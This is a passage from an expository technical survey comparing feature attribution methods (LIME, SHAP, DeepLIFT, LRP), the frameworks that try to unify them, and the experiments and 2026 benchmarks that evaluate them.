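LXT, a library for applying LRP to language models, still uses the link with gradients. Its documentation page *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* describes computing AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient. At the SiLU activation function, which is common in these models, the library replaces the derivative with SiLU(x)/x, which is Ancona and colleagues' ratio. SiLU is zero at zero and the block of layers in the documentation's example has no biases, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference of zero would give the same scores for that block. Attention and normalization layers need their own modifications.

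Recent work uses the scores to change or study models as well as to explain single outputs. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens, the units of text and image that a model reads, to reduce false statements while the model is running. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) scores a model's parameters to guide further training. *CRANE* (2026) scores neurons to find those that matter for a particular language.

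The hallucination paper and CRANE both rely on conservation. The hallucination paper also contrasts LRP with gradient methods, whose values may shrink or explode in deep networks, but this contrast does not hold for every version of LRP. In a ReLU network whose biases keep their shares of the relevance, the ε rule with a negligible ε equals the gradient times the input, so its values shrink or explode whenever that product does.

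## Do other frameworks unify these methods better?

The SHAP paper's class of additive feature attribution methods includes LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP because membership requires only one score per feature. Later frameworks require more, and most exclude at least one of the three.

Networks A and B from the DeepLIFT example compute the same function in different ways, so a network that subtracts B's output from A's always outputs 0. At the input (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale scores for the combined network are A's scores minus B's, which gives −0.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, although neither feature can change the output. A framework that covers DeepLIFT has to allow these scores for a function that is zero everywhere.

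### Modified gradients

In their 2017 paper, Ancona and colleagues grouped four methods by the way they run backwards through a network. Each one multiplies a feature's distance from its reference value r by some version of the gradient. For the methods that work neuron by neuron, the formula is

φi = (xi − ri) × Σ [product of the weights × product of the m(z)]

The sum runs over all paths from feature i to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and one number, m(z), for every activation function it passes through. For gradient × input, m(z) is the slope of the activation function. LRP's ε rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replace that slope with the ratio of the function's output to its input, and DeepLIFT measures both relative to the reference. Integrated Gradients, the fourth member, keeps the ordinary slopes and averages the whole gradient. Because of this shared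 form, a programmer can compute LRP or DeepLIFT scores in a standard library such as TensorFlow by overriding the slopes in a few lines of code.

The form excludes the z+ rule, RevealCancel, the Shapley values and LIME with its text and image kernel. All the paths into a single neuron share the same m(z), so the scores must have the same ratio as the terms that the neuron adds up. For ReLU(x1 − x2) at (3, 1), that ratio is 3 to −1. LRP's basic and ε rules both keep this ratio, but the four excluded methods give others. LIME would be excluded anyway, because the formula needs a network's weights and LIME can explain models that have none, such as random forests.

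Every member also gives a score of zero to a feature that equals its reference value, and in a linear model gives each feature its weight times its distance from the reference. This distance factor separates these methods from methods that report only slopes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor whose final capital is 1.05x1 + 10x2, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The second investment has the larger slope, so it is the better place for the next dollar. But the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Definition 1 admits both the slopes and the contributions without distinguishing them.

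Membership does not guarantee local accuracy. For example, gradient × input violates it for the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), where it assigns zero to both features.

Ancona and colleagues prove a limit on all four methods using a property they call Sensitivity-n, which a method satisfies if the scores of any n features add up to the fall in output when those features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is local accuracy. For the sickness score, Sensitivity-1 requires a score of −3 for each symptom and Sensitivity-2 requires a total of 2, so no pair of scores satisfies both. The four methods all satisfy the property for every n only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and then they give the same scores.

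The framework also handles multiplication poorly. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2), which outputs 4 at (3, 2). With ordinary derivatives for the product, the DeepLIFT formula gives each feature 4, a total of 8 instead of 4. Integrated Gradients gives 8/3 and 4/3, which sum to 4. DeepLIFT's own 2016 rule for products would give 2 and 2, but that rule is not part of the shared form. Ancona and colleagues therefore advise against this version of DeepLIFT for networks that multiply features together, such as recurrent networks with gates.

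### Removing features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, look only at what happens to a model when features go missing. Two of the three had written the SHAP paper. Their formula is simply

scores = E(v)

where v is the value function and E is a rule that summarizes it. A method makes three choices:

1. How to remove features: set them to zero, paint them grey, blur them, replace them with values from the data, or train a new model without them.
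2. Which behaviour to watch: the prediction, or the model's error, for one input or for a whole dataset.
3. How to summarize the result: Shapley values, LIME's regression, the effect of removing one feature at a time, or a choice of the most important subset.

Kernel SHAP and LIME for images both explain the model's prediction, but they differ in how they remove features and how they summarize each feature's influence. Covert and colleagues use these three choices to classify 26 methods, including LIME and the three methods from the SHAP paper that already used Shapley values. The 26 do not include DeepLIFT, LRP or the SHAP paper's Deep SHAP.

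They have to be missing, because E receives only v. The network that subtracts B from A outputs zero for every coalition, and so does a network with no connections. E must therefore give both networks the same scores, but DeepLIFT gives −0.5 and 0.5 to the first and zeros to the second.

Defining the output for a coalition as the sum of its members' DeepLIFT scores does not bring DeepLIFT into the framework of Covert and colleagues, even though the Shapley values of that game would be the DeepLIFT scores. The framework requires the output for a coalition to depend only on the features in it. In network A, x2 has a Rescale score of −0.5 at (3, 1) and −0.75 at (5, 1), although x2 is 1 at both points, so the output for the coalition containing only x2 would depend on x1.

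Like LIME for tables, blurring breaks this condition. It removes detail from an image but leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. Covert and colleagues include both methods anyway. If the condition were optional for every method, the framework would admit any list of scores, as Definition 1 does.

Removal-based methods are implementation invariant unless the removal step uses the model's internal structure, as TreeSHAP's does. Every combination of the framework's three choices is a possible method, and in the journal version, *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new ones. However, the three choices do not always determine the explanation. Two feature-selection methods, L2X and REAL-X, share all three choices but give different results because their helper models are trained differently.

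In the journal version, Covert and colleagues also enter the dispute over missing features, arguing that once one assumes a data distribution, only conditional expectations are consistent with the axioms of probability. They prove that, under certain conditions, every method in the framework measures the information that features carry if it uses conditional expectations to remove them. Methods that remove features in other ways share this result only as far as they approximate conditional expectations.

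### Local function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju's 2022 framework defines an explanation as a simple function that imitates f near the input:

g = the function in a chosen class that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)

Here ξ is a random alteration of the input x, and ℓ measures the error. Each method corresponds to a choice of function class, input alteration and error measure. The methods include LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input.

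The framework's condition on the error measure excludes DeepLIFT. For a network that always outputs zero, the best approximation g is also zero, so the framework cannot produce the nonzero scores that DeepLIFT can give. The basic rule of LRP can equal gradient × input on ReLU networks, so that one rule belongs with LIME in this framework.

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation simpler than the model can fit best in every neighbourhood. The sickness score is a small example: the best fit under LIME's weights is not the best fit under equal weights. A user therefore has to decide which altered inputs matter before choosing a method. This advice follows from their framework, while Definition 1 gives no comparable guidance.

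### Taylor interactions

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, cover DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP, three LRP rules, Shapley values and eight other methods. They expand the model into a Taylor series, a sum of powers and products of the features' distances from the reference. The terms that contain only feature j add up to its independent effect, ψ(j). The terms that contain every feature in a set S and no others add up to the interaction effect J(S). Each score is then a weighted sum of effects:

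φi = Σj w(i, j) ψ(j) + ΣS w(i, S) J(S)

They prove that J(S) equals a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which one can calculate from the outputs for coalitions. In the sickness score each symptom has an independent effect of 5, and the interaction effect is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. Methods differ in the share of the −8 that they give to each symptom:

| Method | Share of the −8 for each symptom | Each symptom's score |
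|---|---|---|
| Each symptom on its own | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1 |
| LIME, table kernel | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| LIME, text and image kernel | 0.999 | −2.99 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −3 |

This clearly explains why the methods disagree. It also distinguishes Shapley values from Integrated Gradients, which divides each term in proportion to the features' powers. Integrated Gradients gives the three features 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 of the term x1² × x2 × x3², while the Shapley value gives each 1/3.

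Deng and colleagues argue that a framework covering more methods is more likely to capture what matters in attribution. The formula alone allows too many possible scores to support that argument. For example, scores of 100 for fever and −98 for cough fit it if fever receives 20 times its own effect and cough receives −19.6 times its own.

Their three principles for a good method supply the missing constraints. A method should leave out little of the Taylor series, give no share of an effect to a feature outside it, and divide each effect into shares that add up to the whole. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, one variant of Integrated Gradients, both DeepLIFT rules and Deep SHAP satisfy these principles. LIME, which Deng and colleagues do not consider, would fail, because in the quiz its text and image kernel gives Carl a share of the interaction between Adam and Ben. Yet scores of 100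 and −98 would still satisfy the principles, with shares of −11.875 and 12.875. Fever's score would be confined to the range from −3 to 5 only if the shares had to lie between 0 and 1.

The conclusion about DeepLIFT has a more serious problem. Deng and colleagues prove their results for DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and most of the LRP rules one layer at a time, treating the layer below as the input. In the network that always outputs zero, every effect is zero, so every weighted sum of effects is zero too. DeepLIFT's scores of −0.5 and 0.5 therefore do not fit the formula once the network has several layers. Their experiments could not reveal this because they tested none of the methods that pass scores back layer by layer. They compared the formulas with the actual scores of seven other methods, on polynomials and on a small network, and found differences below 3 per cent.

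Their criticism of LRP's ε rule also needs correcting. They equate the rule, on ReLU networks, with gradient × input, and fault both for using only the first-order terms of the series. But the series starts from the reference, while gradient × input uses the slope at the input. For 5x1 + 5x2 − 8x1x2 at (1, 1), the first-order term for x1 is 5, while gradient × input is 5 − 8 = −3, which includes the whole interaction. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the framework, expands the model around the input, so there gradient × input does match the first-order terms, apart from a sign.

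The framework lists DeepLIFT, which fits only layer by layer, but omits LIME, which fits exactly when it has no penalty and masks features with a fixed reference.

### Broader claims since 2024

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, made the removal framework more precise for methods that return scores. They split a model into a sum of parts, one for each set of features, by removing groups of features. The parts of the sickness score, with a and b for the two symptoms, are 5a, 5b and −8ab. They call the general construction the canonical additive decomposition. Together with the behaviour to explain, it defines a game v, and a method's scores are

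φi = ΣT α(i, T) v(T)

where T runs over coalitions and the constants α belong to the method.

They show that every valid additive decomposition is an instance of their framework, so being an instance tells a user only that a decomposition is valid. Methods are excluded only because the framework's constants must be the same for every model. This rules out DeepLIFT, which can give a nonzero attribution where every term in the weighted sum is zero. LIME qualifies only if it does not use Lasso to choose features, since that choice depends on the model's outputs.

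Gevaert and Saeys also set out a hierarchy from game theory that classifies the regression methods more precisely than the word "additive" does. The widest class contains all rules that are linear in the game. LIME's text and image kernel belongs only to this class, because it gives Carl, who adds nothing, a nonzero score. If a feature that adds nothing must score zero, each score becomes a weighted sum of that feature's own marginal contributions. Further conditions turn the sum into an average whose weights depend only on coalition size. The Banzhaf value, leave-one-out and LIME's table kernel all meet these conditions. Also requiring the scores to add up to the full total leaves only the Shapley value.

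A rule that holds for the game can fail for the model. For example, the copied feature scored 1/2 even though the model ignored it. Gevaert and Saeys therefore restate such conditions in terms of the model and identify decompositions that guarantee them, so we can infer that a method using one of these decompositions meets the conditions.

In 2025 Taimeskhanov and Garreau defined scores for the simplest functions, those that equal 1 in some region and 0 elsewhere, and built the scores of larger models from those scores. Different choices of scores for the simplest functions lead to different known methods, so the framework shows which choice each method makes.

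A 2025 survey by Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, starts with seven families in place of one formula. LIME is in a family of local imitations. Shapley values are in a family that averages the effects of masking features. LRP, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP are in a third, with the formula

scores = M1 × M2 × … × ML × y

where y holds the output and each matrix M passes scores down one layer. If any matrices were allowed, this formula would exclude nothing, because a suitable matrix turns a nonzero output into any list of numbers. It gains content when a rule fixes the matrices. If every column adds up to 1, for example, the total stays the same from layer to layer, which is LRP's conservation.

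The survey calls the families distinct and orthogonal, meaning that they reflect separate design ideas, but methods from different families can still produce the same scores. Shapley values solve LIME's regression under the Shapley kernel, and LRP's basic rule can equal gradient × input, which the survey puts in another family. Deng and colleagues treat such links separately as reformulations.

### The frameworks compared

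| Framework | Which of LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP | What it excludes | What it proves about members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive form (2017) | All three | No rule that gives one score per feature | Nothing without further properties |
| Modified gradients (2017) | DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, LRP's ε rule | LIME, Shapley values, RevealCancel, the z+ rule | They agree on linear models; outside these, they cannot all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n |
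| Feature removal (2020) | LIME | DeepLIFT, LRP, Integrated Gradients | Each one summarizes a game; removal by conditional expectation links them to information theory |
| Local function approximation (2022) | LIME, and LRP's basic rule on ReLU networks | DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM | They recover a model simple enough to imitate exactly; none fits best in every neighbourhood |
| Taylor interactions (2023) | DeepLIFT and LRP, mostly one layer at a time | Nothing without the three principles | How each one divides interactions |
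| Canonical additive decomposition (2024) | LIME without feature selection | DeepLIFT, LRP | Each score is a fixed weighted sum of coalition outputs |
| Seven families (2025) | All three, in two families | Little, until a rule fixes the weights or matrices | A common formula within each family |

### Why no framework holds all three

The frameworks that constrain the methods they include cover either LIME or DeepLIFT, but not both. Those that start from coalitions leave out DeepLIFT and LRP, and the one that starts from gradients leaves out LIME. This suggests that regression on coalitions and propagation through a network are separate families. They share an output format and are linked by approximations that hold under conditions such as linearity.

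The methods divide by what information their scores use. This doesn't exactly match the split between regressions and backward passes, because gradient × input and Integrated Gradients also use backward passes. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 3) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) at (1, 4), both with a reference of (0, 0), each output 0 with neither feature, 0 with x1 alone, 2 with x2 alone and 3 with both. Every method that uses only these four outputs gives the two models the same scores, and the Shapley values are 0.5 and 2.5 in both cases. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 2.25 for the first model and 0.6 and 2.4 for the second, because it also uses the model's slopes between the reference and the input. Its scores still depend only on the function the network computes, so equivalent networks get the same scores. DeepLIFT gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients at these single neurons,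 but in deeper networks its scores also depend on the network's structure.

LRP falls on both sides of that last line, depending on the rule and on how it treats the biases.

A principle that covered all three methods would have to apply inside the network as well as to its inputs. The nearest candidate is Chen and colleagues' description of the DeepLIFT rules as small Shapley calculations at each neuron. On this description, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP do the same kind of calculation, but DeepLIFT does it for a separate game at each neuron and Kernel SHAP does it for one game over the whole model. Only the chain rule connects the neuron games to the whole-model game, and it is not exact for Shapley values.

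## Did experiments show that the unified values are better explanations?

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP values mainly with a theorem, but a theorem cannot show that people find the scores sensible or that the scores help predict what a model will do. They therefore added two experiments. In one, people divided credit in two small games. In the other, they used each method to choose which pixels to remove from images of handwritten digits.

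### How people divided the credit

Lundberg and Lee recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people are paid for small tasks. Thirty people explained the sickness score of 2 for a patient with both fever and cough. Another 52 read a story about the three men and their $5 quiz prize. Both groups divided the output among the inputs, and Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer with each method's scores. They assumed that a good explanation agrees with the one given by a person who understands the model.

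"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" reported that people's explanations agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. A reviewer called the match with SHAP perfect, so the most common answers were presumably 1 and 1 for the symptoms, and $3, $2 and $0 for the players. LIME's text and image kernel gives each symptom about −3, and DeepLIFT's original rule for a maximum gives the whole $5 to the best player.

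The task favoured SHAP because participants had to divide up a total, so their answers had to satisfy local accuracy. The two symptoms are also interchangeable, so anyone who divides 2 between them without favouring one will answer 1 and 1, whether or not they follow the reasoning behind the Shapley value.

The prize is only a slightly better test. Dividing it in proportion to the men's correct answers gives them $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which round to the Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0. Scores of 12, 6 and 0 would have distinguished the two rules, since the Shapley values would be $9, $3 and $0 and the proportional shares $8, $4 and $0. Lundberg and Lee also report only the most common answer, which may have come from a minority of the participants.

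Even a perfect match would only show that people find this division fair, not that the scores are faithful to the model or useful. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a Shapley value of 2, since the average output is 0. The large positive score might lead them to raise x further, but that would lower the output, because 2 is its maximum.

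People's intuitions do not always favour the Shapley value either. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which beetles grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley values still give each mutation 1/6 of the credit, and the temperature 2/3. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2019 user test that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

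### Turning an 8 into a 3

The digit experiment tests the scores against the model's output. Lundberg and Lee took the network and the example from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper. They used each method's scores to choose 20 per cent of the pixels (about 157 of 784) whose removal should make the network classify the digit as a 3 instead of an 8. They measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two digits, over 20 random images.

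The comparison covered the original DeepLIFT, its 2017 version, Kernel SHAP and LIME. Kernel SHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples, or about 64 per pixel, and LIME treated every pixel as a separate feature instead of grouping pixels into patches. Lundberg and Lee report that the methods closer to SHAP values did better.

The experiment gives some evidence that those methods rank pixels well, at least for one pair of digits and one small network. It doesn't test the properties that single out the Shapley values. Doubling every score would leave the same pixels at the top of the list, so a method could badly violate local accuracy and still get the best result.

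The methods also explained different quantities. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalized version of the last linear layer, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the model's output. A difference between DeepLIFT's results and those of the other two could therefore come from the quantity explained as well as from how each method divides it among the input features.

### What the reviewers said

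The three reviews that NIPS published for Lundberg and Lee's paper were favourable overall, but two raised doubts about the claim that SHAP values are superior. Reviewer 1, who called that claim "contentious", wrote that Lundberg and Lee had chosen the two games to favour SHAP. The reviewer's counterexample is an image-network filter whose negative bias means that it gives a positive output only when the image matches a pattern well enough. When the output is zero, a person might assign zero to every pixel. SHAP values may still be positive for pixels that resemble the pattern and negative for the rest, even if the image is white noise. In a smaller example, the neuron ReLU(t − 5) from the DeepLIFT comparison has an output of 0, but its inputs have Shapley values of ½ and −½.

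Reviewer 1 also found an error in Max SHAP, the paper's fast algorithm for the Shapley values of a maximum. Suppose a is 10 with a reference of 9, and b is 6 with a reference of 0. The maximum rises from 9 to 10 because of a alone, so the correct scores are 1 for a and 0 for b, but the submitted algorithm gave b a score of 3. The reviewer suspected that the tests had used only inputs with the same reference, as the three men have.

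The reviewer also complained that the digit experiment left out LIME. Lundberg and Lee had explained in the submission that LIME's standard software groups pixels into patches, but the reviewer did not see why they could not adapt their own code. The final paper includes LIME with single pixels and keeps the two games. After the revision, Reviewer 1 wrote that Lundberg and Lee had addressed the concerns.

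Reviewer 2, who found local accuracy "too restrictive", proposed a sanity check. If a model is already a simple sum over features that are 0 or 1, its explanation should be the model itself. SHAP fails this check. For f = 4x, where x is 1 half the time, the SHAP value at x = 1 is 4 × (1 − ½) = 2, not 4, because SHAP values measure departures from the average output. The SHAP paper's formula for linear models also has the wrong offset. It uses the model's constant, here 0, so the offset and SHAP value add up to 2 when the output is 4. The offset should be the average output, which is 2.

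Reviewer 3 raised no such objection and considered the experiments supportive.

### Additive methods on additive models

If a model is a sum of separate parts, the right explanation is known, and an additive method should find it. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built such models and compared the parts' true contributions with the scores from five methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and SHAPR, which estimates conditional Shapley values.

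Each part could involve several features, as in x1 + log(x1 × x4). A method that gives one score per feature cannot match such a part directly, so Carmichael and Scheirer grouped the features that share a part and compared the sums for each group. The table gives the errors of three methods on real data. An error of 0 means the scores point in the same direction as the true contributions, and 1 means they are unrelated.

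| Data | Type of model | LIME | Kernel SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Sum of smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Sum of small networks | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Sum of smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 | |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Sum of small networks | 0.062 | 0.001 | |
| FICO (credit) | Sum of smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 | |
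| FICO (credit) | Sum of small networks | 0.193 | 0.001 | |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

The gap is very large, but much of it follows from how a correct answer is defined. In an additive model, a feature's background Shapley value is its own contribution minus the average of that contribution. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, so exact Shapley values would have no error. By the same reasoning, the Shapley values of a group of interacting features add up to the group's contribution. Kernel SHAP's remaining errors should therefore come from estimation, which gets harder with more features.

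LIME fits slopes, and Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each slope by the feature's value to get a contribution. For x1² + x2 at (3, 9), the true contributions are 9 and 9. A linear fit very close to that point has slopes of 6 and 1, which become 18 and 9. LIME's slopes are correct, but multiplying them by the feature values gives the wrong contribution for x1. SHAPR is at a different disadvantage, because its conditional expectations spread credit over correlated features by design.

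Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 synthetic formulas. Every method's errors grew with the number of features and interactions, and Kernel SHAP's stayed the smallest. Carmichael and Scheirer call their answer to the title's question "a nuanced 'no'".

Their method reveals little about ordinary deep networks. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) note in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that if all the features interact, they form a single group and the comparison becomes pointless. It can then check only the total, which any method with local accuracy gets right. Sarpong and Commey similarly criticize tests that reward scores for adding up to the output, since methods designed to add up pass trivially.

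### Transformers do not add

Language models are far from additive. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer cannot be additive except in trivial cases. An additive model gives each word a weight and sums the weights, so "perfect perfect" should score higher than "perfect". An attention layer instead takes a weighted average of the words' value vectors. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are, so repeating the word does not change the output.

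The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each word's position in the text. With them, a transformer could in principle count the words, though Leemann and colleagues argue that one of reasonable size could not learn to do so for every text. They tested this by training unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on texts from a ten-word vocabulary, labelled by an additive rule in which "perfect" was worth 1.5. The models' outputs stayed almost constant as "perfect" was repeated, whereas ordinary fully connected networks learned the rule well.

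Kernel SHAP then gave "perfect" too high a score in short texts and too low a score in long ones because the model had learned the wrong rule. If a model outputs 4.5 for one or more copies and 0 for an empty text, Shapley values give a single copy 4.5, each of three copies 1.5 and each of nine copies 0.5. These scores describe the model correctly, but nobody could recover the original rule from them.

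Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each word two numbers. One is the word's value on its own, and the other is its importance, which determines its weight in the average when other words are present. SLALOM therefore falls outside Definition 1.

Leemann and colleagues compared the methods on real reviews by removing up to ten random words and using each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. The version of SLALOM designed for this task had an error 70 per cent lower than LRP, the next best method. The additive methods had similar errors, and the researchers suggest this may be the limit for linear explanations. Part of SLALOM's gain may come from the fitting, because this version is trained on texts with a few words removed, like those in the test.

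SLALOM's advantage disappears on a test that considers only the order of the words. The table shows the results for film reviews; lower numbers are better.

| Model | SLALOM | Kernel SHAP | LIME | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.557 |
| DistilBERT | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.495 |
| GPT-2 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.230 | 0.069 | 0.454 |

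LIME and Kernel SHAP are practically tied on the first two models, but LIME's result is more than five times worse on GPT-2. Integrated Gradients, which also fits the additive form, does badly on all three.

### Do methods of the same form agree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. All but one said the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

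Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. They did not test DeepLIFT or LRP. The amount of agreement depended heavily on the data:

- On images divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP nearly agreed. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, and 82 per cent of the top patches had the same position and the same sign in both.
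- On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the top words.
- On COMPAS, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for several of the defendants.
- Between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, the correlation across pixels was 0.001.

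Sharing the additive form is therefore a poor guide to whether two methods will agree. Removing features in the same way may matter more, since LIME and Kernel SHAP both switch off whole patches, but that was not enough to make them agree on text.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose Kernel SHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. However, in 86 per cent of responses about how to resolve disagreements, they either gave a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. Kernel SHAP's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its scores are more accurate.

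### Benchmarks from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT and LRP on 565 photographs and two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and averages the network's score for the correct class as the first 20 per cent are removed. A low average means the method found pixels the network relied on. Another test counts how often the point with the highest attribution lies on the object.

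| Method | Removal, VGG-16 | Removal, ResNet-50 | On the object, VGG-16 | On the object, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, γ rule | 7.89 | 4.43 | 79% | 83% |
| LRP, ε rule | 8.17 | 4.91 | 81% | 70% |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 9.32 | 5.29 | 70% | 73% |
| Plain gradient | 10.96 | 5.91 | 74% | 56% |
| LIME | 12.62 | 5.99 | 97% | 93% |
| Kernel SHAP | 12.82 | 5.81 | 95% | 97% |

(The γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions.)

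The two tests rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored about 80 patches per image, not single pixels. This hurts them in the removal test, because they cannot pick out the most important pixels within a patch, but helps them in the pointing test, where a hit requires only one pixel of the top patch to fall on the object. On a third network, a vision transformer, Kernel SHAP lost its lead in the pointing test when a single random pixel from the top patch was used instead.

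A further test removes square blocks of 39 by 39 pixels, which is fairer to methods that score patches. On VGG-16, LRP still leads, with 5.08 for the γ rule and 5.49 for the ε rule, against 5.79 for LIME, 6.05 for DeepLIFT and 6.14 for Kernel SHAP. LRP had an advantage, though, because its settings were chosen on 50 separate images while the other three methods ran with fixed settings. The ε rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which the SHAP paper treats as equivalent up to the choice of reference, get different results on both networks.

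On tabular data, the evidence is mixed. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaces the top features with their average values and correlates the size of the scores with the change in the model's output. For neural networks, the average correlation was 0.63 for SHAP, 0.51 for DeepLIFT and 0.28 for LIME. In a second comparison, the correlations were similar for SHAP (0.62) and DeepLIFT (0.54), but LIME's fell to −0.07.

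*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) finds a small advantage for LIME over SHAP. It explains many models that predict about equally well and checks whether the order of the scores matches the order of the features' effects. Random scores would have a rank correlation of about 0. On California house prices the correlation was 0.71 for LIME and 0.63 for SHAP, and on wine quality it was 0.31 for LIME and 0.29 for SHAP.

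A method may do well on such tests and still not reveal what a model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a faint watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They added the watermark to test images and measured how much of the score it received.

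Five methods, including two LRP rules and a gradient-based version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in its share of the score, while the training version explained at most 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous shapes in the image, much as a simple edge detector does.

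The scores may still be right about the individual outputs. Networks trained without watermarked images became less accurate on images with watermarks, so the watermark affected what they computed. But the scores highlighted the watermark both in networks that had learned to rely on it and in networks that had not, so they would not have helped someone tell the two apart.
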